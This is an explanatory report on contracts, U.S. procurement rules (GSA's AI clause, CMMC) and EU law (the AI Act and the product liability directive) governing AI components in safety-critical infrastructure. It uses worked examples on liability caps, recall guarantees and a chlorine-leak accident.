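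The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a deviation from GSA's regulations, which lets the agency use it before formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA planned to include the clause in its main catalogue of standing contracts on 6 November. GSA has given no date for the formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment.

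### Little about physical safety

GSA narrowed the clause to language models, which excluded nearly every kind of component whose failures matter most in cars, aircraft and industrial plants. The March draft could have applied to a camera that recognises people or a detector that monitors pumps, if an agency had bought one through GSA. The final clause covers chatbots, AI agents, document tools and similar products in which a language model is a material feature.

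This was only a partial loss, because much of the March draft made no sense for a pump detector, which doesn't answer political questions. But a buyer of such a detector could have benefited from the rights to get a list of AI components, be notified of changes and run its own tests. GSA could have kept those rights for all AI and applied the rules about neutral answers only to language models.

Even for language models, "safety" in the clause mostly means limits on what a model will say or do. Neither draft requires a hazard analysis, a maximum rate of dangerous errors, a runtime monitor or a fallback.

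Some of the privacy rules could make diagnosis harder. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes the June revision's "eyes off" controls, which include logs that record processing activity without capturing government data. If a model omitted a critical alarm from a summary, such a log would show the supplier when the model ran, but not which alarms it received or what it wrote. The agency would have to keep its own copies of the alarms and the summary and release them to the supplier's engineers for the investigation. The drafts do require a summary of the steps between input and output, which would help, although a model's account of its own steps may be wrong.

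The March draft also barred a system from refusing to answer on the basis of the supplier's policies. Lawyers disagreed about whether the June version kept this rule. Letson and colleagues list it among the provisions that stayed, while Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, say GSA removed it. In a plant, such a rule would need an exception for a component designed to withhold answers that are probably wrong.

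### Warranties and accuracy guarantees

A private operator buying a learned component has only the promises it can negotiate. A warranty is a contractual promise about the product, for example that it will work as described in its documentation. Software suppliers often disclaim all other warranties and limit the remedy to correcting the fault or refunding part of the fee. A promise to match the documentation gives the buyer little protection if the product is described there only as one that "detects anomalies".

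An accuracy guarantee is more specific, but a device that never raises an alarm could meet it when hazards are rare. The operator needs guarantees of recall and of the number of false alarms. The contract also needs to state the conditions in which those guarantees apply and who decides whether an event counts.

Rare events also make a guarantee hard to enforce. Suppose a supplier guarantees 90% recall, and the plant has ten real hazards in a year. The supplier meets the guarantee if the detector flags at least nine. If the true recall is only 80%, the chance of that is

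0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 38%

So an inadequate detector would pass in more than a third of years. A better detector, with a true recall of 95%, would fail by chance in about 9% of years, which gives even a good supplier a reason to refuse the guarantee. Both sides can stage faults to get more events, provided they agree on the method beforehand.

Commercial contracts are mostly confidential, so there is little direct evidence of what suppliers accept, but the dispute with GSA offers some. Sellers resisted open-ended responsibility for other companies' models, and won protection for trade secrets and a limit on removal costs. In June, they also won a right to written notice and a chance to correct violations before the government could end a contract over them, according to Crowell & Moring (*GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). GSA still kept its right to test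 and the requirement that sellers notify it of harmful changes. A private buyer may have a better chance of getting these two terms than a promise to pay for accidents, because they cost a supplier less.

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers follow GSA's clause in combining notice of a new model with access to it and tests by the buyer, but acknowledges that they lack GSA's bargaining power. A plant might have no real emergency during thirty days with a new detector. The operator could still run both versions on recordings of past faults, and refuse the update if the new one misses a fault that the old one caught.

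### Caps on liability

A liability cap is the most a supplier will pay if it breaks the contract. Software suppliers often set it at roughly one year's fees and exclude indirect losses such as lost production. A year's fees may cover most of the harm caused by an office program but almost none of the harm caused by a component in a chemical plant.

Suppose an operator pays $200,000 a year for a detector, and each year there is a 1% chance that a missed hazard causes a $20 million accident. The supplier could halve that chance by spending $50,000 a year on better testing. This would reduce the expected loss by $100,000 a year (0.5% of $20 million), which is twice what the improvement costs. Whether the supplier gains from paying for it depends on the cap on its liability.

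| Cap | Supplier pays after an accident | Operator pays | Supplier's expected saving from better testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $200,000 | $19.8 million | $1,000 a year |
| $2 million | $2 million | $18 million | $10,000 a year |
| $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $50,000 a year |
| No cap | $20 million | Nothing | $100,000 a year |

With a cap of one year's fees, the supplier would spend $50,000 to save $1,000. It would break even only if the cap were raised to $10 million. Both figures hold only if the operator can prove that the supplier's breach caused the accident, which it may be unable to do without good logs.

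Suppliers have a reasonable case for liability caps. Covering the whole expected loss would cost $200,000 a year, which would double the price. One accident could also bankrupt a small company and leave all its customers without support. The operator decides how much to rely on the detector, and if the operator removes a pressure valve because the detector seems reliable, the supplier should not have to pay for the resulting explosion.

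The parties could compromise by setting a higher cap for failures within the supplier's control, such as shipping an altered model file or concealing a known defect, and a lower cap for the rest. Alternatively, the operator could pay the $50,000 for the extra testing itself, since the testing would save it about $99,000 a year in expected losses. It would then need a way to verify that the supplier had done the testing.

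A liability cap binds only the two companies that agree to it, so an injured bystander may still be able to sue the supplier, depending on the law. European law is about to make such claims easier. The problem also largely disappears when one company builds and runs the system, as Waymo does, because it cannot use a contract to pass the cost of a crash from its engineers to its taxi service.

### Audits, logs and insurance

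An audit right lets the buyer, or someone it appoints, inspect the supplier's records and practices. Suppliers may offer an existing auditor's report instead, because they don't want hundreds of customers sending inspection teams. Such a report is adequate for questions about office security but less useful after an accident, when the buyer needs to know how the supplier trained and tested a particular version of a model. A buyer can accept the standard report in ordinary years and reserve the right to a specific inspection after a serious failure.

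The contract should be similarly precise about log access, stating what the logs contain, how long the supplier keeps them and how quickly it must hand them over. GSA's 90-day preservation period runs from the incident, which helps with a break-in that somebody has noticed but would not preserve the training records for a backdoor planted two years earlier. The supplier should keep a learned component's training records for at least as long as any version trained on the same data remains in use.

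Insurance can pay for losses above a cap, but an exclusion removes a stated kind of loss from the policy. Cyber policies often exclude injury and physical damage, while a general liability policy may exclude losses caused by a cyberattack or by AI. A plant could then have no cover under either policy for an explosion caused by an attack on its learned controller. An exclusion for "generative AI" would probably leave a pump detector insured, but one for any use of AI would not.

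In the example above, an operator with a $200,000 cap and an AI exclusion would bear $19.8 million itself. Before signing the contract, operators should therefore check how both policies would treat the same hypothetical accident. They should also check the supplier's insurance, because a supplier with $1 million and no cover could not pay a claim anywhere near a $10 million cap.

### Security or paperwork?

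CMMC comes closest to testing whether purchase conditions can improve security, although it certifies how contractors protect information rather than whether AI works. According to ClearanceJobs, earlier defence rules already required contractors to follow security standards but took their word that they did. Congress began the move towards certification in the fiscal 2020 defence law. The programme took until autumn 2025 to finalise, and the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments before they became a general requirement.

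The Pentagon suspended the phase 2 requirements because it expected their cost and complexity to drive small companies out of defence work. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) put the cost of compliance for small businesses at more than $7 billion. The Pentagon then asked for comments and received 997 responses. According to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which relays reporting by Federal News Network, respondents often cited the cost of software licences, specialised systems and documentation, and confusion about which information they had to protect. Some also complained about the price of assessments.

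Those answers weaken the case for the suspension. Contractors have to buy the systems whether or not anyone inspects them, because the security rules still apply. If the systems are the main expense, cancelling inspections saves relatively little, unless some companies had been planning not to comply. Some of the documentation, by contrast, exists only to satisfy an assessor, while some helps staff to run a secure network, but the published summary doesn't separate the two.

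The Cyber AB, the body that accredits CMMC's assessors, calls self-assessment a failed method in its *Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI*. It has an interest in outside assessments, but companies can have a financial incentive to overstate their compliance. Suppose the required controls cost a company $300,000, and falsely claiming to have them would cost it $3 million if discovered. A company that cared only about money would comply only if it expected a chance of discovery above 10%. Without assessors, discovery depends on a breach, a whistleblower or a government investigation. The threat of a penalty is real, since Jenner & Block (*Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*) notes that the Justice Department treats false claims about cybersecurity as possible fraud against the government.

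By late October, a Pentagon task force had outlined options that included clearer guidance, credit for work done under other security schemes and a narrower restart, but the Pentagon had not approved any of them. None of this shows how many break-ins certification would have prevented, which is what a buyer would most want to know.

In AI contracts, an assessor can verify some things much better than others. An outsider can check in an afternoon whether a supplier signs its model files and restricts access to its training data. But the supplier's engineers have to demonstrate that they can trace a missed alarm to its cause.

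A private buyer can tie payment to that demonstration, for example by withholding 10% of the yearly fee until the supplier finds a planted fault within ten days, using only the logs the contract provides. In the earlier example, the supplier would have $20,000 a year at stake, compared with the $1,000 it would expect to save by making an accident less likely.

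## European law: the AI Act and product liability

American buyers mostly have to negotiate for logs, incident notices and help with diagnosis. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will make some of these compulsory for certain AI in infrastructure. Its main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed most of them until December 2027. A new product liability directive will make it easier for people injured by defective software to claim compensation. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

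### When infrastructure AI counts as high-risk

The Act allows "high-risk" AI but attaches extra duties to it. One way for a system to be high-risk is to have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as serving as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the networks that supply electricity, heating, gas and water.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or efficiency, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

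The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, set a narrower test. Under the draft, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Its user must also be an operator that a member state has officially identified as critical. The draft sorts examples as follows.

| Use of AI | High-risk? | Main reason |
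|---|---|---|
| Monitoring pressure in a drinking water network | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Warning a grid control centre of likely outages | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Forecasting electricity demand | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecasting grid imbalances | No | It has no direct link to harm |
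| Predicting maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
| Watching a grid's communication network for intruders | No | It serves only cybersecurity |

The line between the second and third rows seems unclear, since both systems warn staff who then decide what to do. The Commission also accepts that a bad imbalance forecast can affect grid stability, yet leaves such forecasts out.

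The two texts could differ on a model that sets the chlorine dose at a water plant to save money. The model optimises a process and protects nothing, so the draft's test would probably exclude it. But a wrong dose could poison people, so the July definition appears to include it. The Commission wrote the draft before the EU adopted that definition. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, expected a final version by the end of 2026.

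### The cybersecurity exclusion

The exclusion of components used only for cybersecurity could apply to the attack detectors in water plants, depending largely on the purpose the supplier states. A detector sold to catch dangerous conditions whatever their cause performs one of the safety functions in the Commission's draft, but the same software sold only to catch intruders is probably excluded. A supplier that wants to avoid the duties therefore has a reason to advertise the detector only for catching intruders.

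The European Commission points out that an operator's tender may require a product to meet the high-risk rules without revealing whether the state has identified the operator as critical. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the same system is not high-risk under the Act when an operator without that status uses it. A small water utility could still copy the requirements into its contract, but it would have to enforce them itself.

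### AI inside regulated products

A system is also high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already covers, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside assessment of the product. A sepsis alarm could qualify under the medical device rules. For cars and aircraft, the EU leaves most of the detail to the laws for those sectors.

The factory camera that stops a robot arm falls under machinery, which the European Union has just moved into this second group. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until specific machinery standards exist, makers may rely on the standards for the AI Act.

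### What suppliers and operators must do

The Act calls the supplier a "provider" and the operator a "deployer". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full text with the July changes marked. The following duties are the most relevant to diagnosis and security.

| Subject | Duty |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The supplier identifies foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduces them, and tests against measures and thresholds it has set in advance |
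| Records (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system logs events automatically, and supplier and operator each keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The design lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it safely |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | The system reaches an appropriate level of all three and keeps it |
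| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | The supplier collects and analyses data on how the system performs in use |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | The supplier reports them to the authorities and investigates |
| Operation (Article 26) | The operator follows the instructions, assigns competent staff, watches the system, and suspends it and tells the supplier if it may be dangerous |

The incident rules come closest to requiring a diagnosis. Serious incidents include deaths, serious injuries, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The supplier must normally report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, but within 10 days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure, and must then investigate. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the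 cause. This should prevent the supplier from unintentionally destroying evidence by retraining the system.

Near misses do not count as serious incidents, so if a detector fails to detect a chlorine leak but a technician smells it in time, the supplier may never have to report the failure. The monitoring duty covers such a failure only if the operator reports it to the supplier. Six months of logs may also be too little to trace slow drift.

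### Accuracy and security without an exchange rate

Article 15 of the AI Act requires both accuracy and security. The supplier must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and guard against attacks specific to AI, including poisoned data and inputs designed to fool the model. The supplier may use backups or fail-safe plans to make the system robust. The Act sets no minimum figure for accuracy, robustness or security, and no rule for how much accuracy a supplier may give up to gain security.

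That exchange can be a real engineering choice. Suppose a supplier trains a model to resist altered inputs. Its error rate on ordinary inputs rises from 3% to 6%, but the share of attacks that succeed falls from 60% to 20%. If q is the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, the change reduces the total number of errors when

0.40q > 0.03(1 − q), so q > 7%

Few plants would face attacks that often. But if a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the change is worthwhile once q exceeds about 0.075%, or one input in 1,300. Either version of the model could be "appropriate" under Article 15. The supplier has to justify its choice in its risk analysis, and a buyer who estimates q or the harm differently may reasonably prefer the other version.

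The Act therefore works more like a minimum threshold in a tender than like a weighted score. A supplier cannot make up for an unprotected model file with excellent accuracy, but nobody has specified the threshold. Leaving out figures is defensible because no single number would suit both a pressure monitor and a traffic light controller, but it means buyers must still compare products themselves.

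They will also rely on the supplier's own checks. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones may currently require an outside assessor, so the supplier of a water or grid component assesses its own product. Authorities can investigate afterwards and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The objections to self-assessment in American defence contracts apply here too.

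### When one company builds on another's model

A company that turns another supplier's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. For example, a utility might buy an anomaly detector meant for saving energy and use it as a leak alarm. In July the European Union specified that the original supplier must then give the new provider technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

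This could help greatly with diagnosis, because a utility rarely knows how a bought model has failed elsewhere. But the original supplier is exempt from the duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will probably add such a clause to their terms. A buyer should check for one before repurposing a product, since it could leave the buyer with a provider's duties and no right to the supplier's records.

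### The delay and the missing standards

The EU adopted the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July. It changed the starting dates for high-risk systems as follows.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main reason was a lack of technical standards. Words such as "appropriate" need test methods to make them specific, and the European standards bodies are writing these at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's official journal, authorities presume that a supplier who follows the standard complies with the part of the Act it covers. The EU described the standards as late in its July regulation. Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities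 to enforce the rules.

The Commission's guidelines, due in February 2026, were also late, and more than 110 EU-based companies were among those lobbying for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Their case is fair for accuracy and robustness, because a supplier that invents its own tests in 2026 might have to repeat the work when the standard is published, and two authorities might judge the same product differently.

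The case for postponement is weaker for logging and incident reports. An engineer can record a model's inputs, outputs and version without waiting for a European standard, and the 2025 guidance on industrial AI already recommends most of this. The EU could have applied these duties on time and postponed the rest.

Some high-risk systems will stay outside the rules even after 2027. A supplier that lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the starting date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no such deadline for private operators.

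This exemption spares suppliers from redesigning products that already work, but it discourages them from fixing flaws. A supplier that discovers a serious flaw in 2029 might have to bring the whole product up to the Act's standard if it redesigns the model, but might have no obligations under the Act if it leaves the model unchanged. Buyers can remove that incentive by writing contracts that require compliance from the start.

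Under the new dates, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring after sale, only three months before infrastructure suppliers must start this monitoring.

### Security duties in other laws

Two further EU laws fill part of the gap. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers products with digital elements, including controllers and software. Manufacturers must design them securely, list their software components, and fix vulnerabilities during a support period. As adopted, the law requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 2026 and to meet most other duties from December 2027. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them.

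NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, places duties on operators in sectors such as energy, transport, health and wastewater, according to EUbusiness. Operators must manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and give an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *New rules to boost cybersecurity of EU’s critical entities and networks* (2024).

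An attack detector that is exempt from the AI Act because it is a cybersecurity tool would normally still fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, which would require its supplier to protect it from intruders. But neither law sets a minimum recall or a maximum false alarm rate, so a well-protected detector that misses most attacks could comply with both.

### Who can claim for defective software

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. They must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and expressly includes software.

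The original text of the new product liability directive applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). The old rules covered only products placed on the market before that date, so neither law would have covered a product placed on the market that day. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December". Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

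Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury and damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes. A supplier cannot limit what it owes an injured person through a contract, such as a liability cap agreed with the plant.

Courts judge a defect by the safety that people are entitled to expect. They must consider a product's ability to keep learning, its required cybersecurity and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so. The last factor matters for hazard detectors, because even one with 95% recall misses one hazard in twenty. The supplier could argue that it disclosed this figure and told the plant to keep a second sensor. An injured visitor could answer that nobody had shown them the instructions. The directive leaves the court to weigh these arguments.

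### Updates and attacks

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The European Union's product liability directive removes this defence where the cause is software under the manufacturer's control, including a faulty update or the lack of one needed for safety. The directive does not require updates, but a supplier that can still update a detector and lets it drift until it misses a leak may be liable.

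An attacker's contribution to the harm does not reduce a supplier's liability if the product was also defective. For example, an intruder might be able to replace a model file because the supplier never required a signature. If a court considers the missing signature check a defect, it can hold the supplier liable for all of the damage.

Suppliers are still not liable if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has excluded this defence. The defence suits machine learning rather well, since a supplier might argue that nobody can find every fault in a neural network. The claimant could reply that a known test, such as trying the detector on a faulty sensor, would have found this particular fault.

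A utility that trains its own detector counts as the detector's manufacturer. A utility may also count as the manufacturer if it substantially changes a model it bought, without the supplier's consent, and puts it back into service.

### A chlorine leak, with and without logs

Suppose a water utility buys a newly released leak detector that counts as high-risk in January 2028. In March, chlorine escapes from a tank and no alarm sounds. The gas injures a delivery driver and ruins her van, which she also uses at weekends. The utility loses €3 million in equipment and output.

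If the detector kept usable logs, the driver can ask a court to make the supplier disclose them once she has shown that her claim is plausible. The court can protect trade secrets and require the supplier to present the evidence in an understandable form. Suppose the logs show that correct readings reached the detector 90 seconds before the driver was hurt, and that a version installed in February classed them as normal. An engineer replays the readings through the January version, which raises the alarm. The driver then has strong evidence of a defect, and the supplier cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale, because it supplied the February update.

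The same logs could clear the supplier by showing that the detector raised the alarm in time but the utility had disconnected the siren. The driver would then have to claim against the utility under national law, usually by proving negligence.

Without logs, she may be unable to tell whether the sensor, the detector or the siren failed. A court presumes a defect if the supplier fails to disclose relevant evidence, but the duty covers only evidence the supplier has. A supplier that recorded nothing could argue that it has withheld nothing. The directive gives the driver other ways to obtain a presumption:

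- **Obvious malfunction.** Silence in a room full of chlorine may be enough, if she can show that the detector was switched on and connected.
- **Breach of a safety rule.** The AI Act will require this detector to keep logs. She would have to persuade the court that the rule is meant to protect people from injuries like hers.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or that it caused the damage, once she shows that this is likely.

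The supplier may rebut any of these presumptions, but it would have little to do so with.

Whether this rewards good logging depends on how often courts presume a defect when logs are missing. Suppose there are 100 such accidents, each causing €400,000 of damage to the injured person, and the detector was at fault in 40. With perfect logs, suppliers pay for those 40, or €16 million. If logs are missing and courts presume a defect in 70 cases, suppliers pay €28 million, so logging would have saved them €120,000 per accident. If courts presume a defect in only 20 cases, suppliers pay €8 million and are better off without logs. Member states have to publish final judgments from their higher courts, so suppliers will eventually learn which figure is closer to what courts do.

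The utility cannot recover its €3 million under the directive, because it is a company. A self-employed driver could not claim for a van used only for work either. The utility has to rely on its contract, where a cap of one year's fees might limit recovery to €200,000. Many detector failures damage only equipment, and the directive gives suppliers no new reason to prevent them.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

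The driver's position is weakest if the utility was at fault, for example because staff ignored the alarm. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a person's fault led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

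On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament argued over the withdrawal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right, who led Parliament's work on the July changes, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that the Commission defended its decision. A few days earlier, the Socialist member Brando Benifei had discussed with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, how difficult it is to assign responsibility along the supply chain.

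The new product liability rules already treat a defective detector that causes a plant accident much like a defective charger, as in van Sparrentak's comparison. Kokalari's reply omits that the AI Act regulates suppliers and operators but does not itself compensate the people they injure. An injured person who blames the operator must still rely on national law, and the rules on proof and access to the operator's logs will differ between countries.
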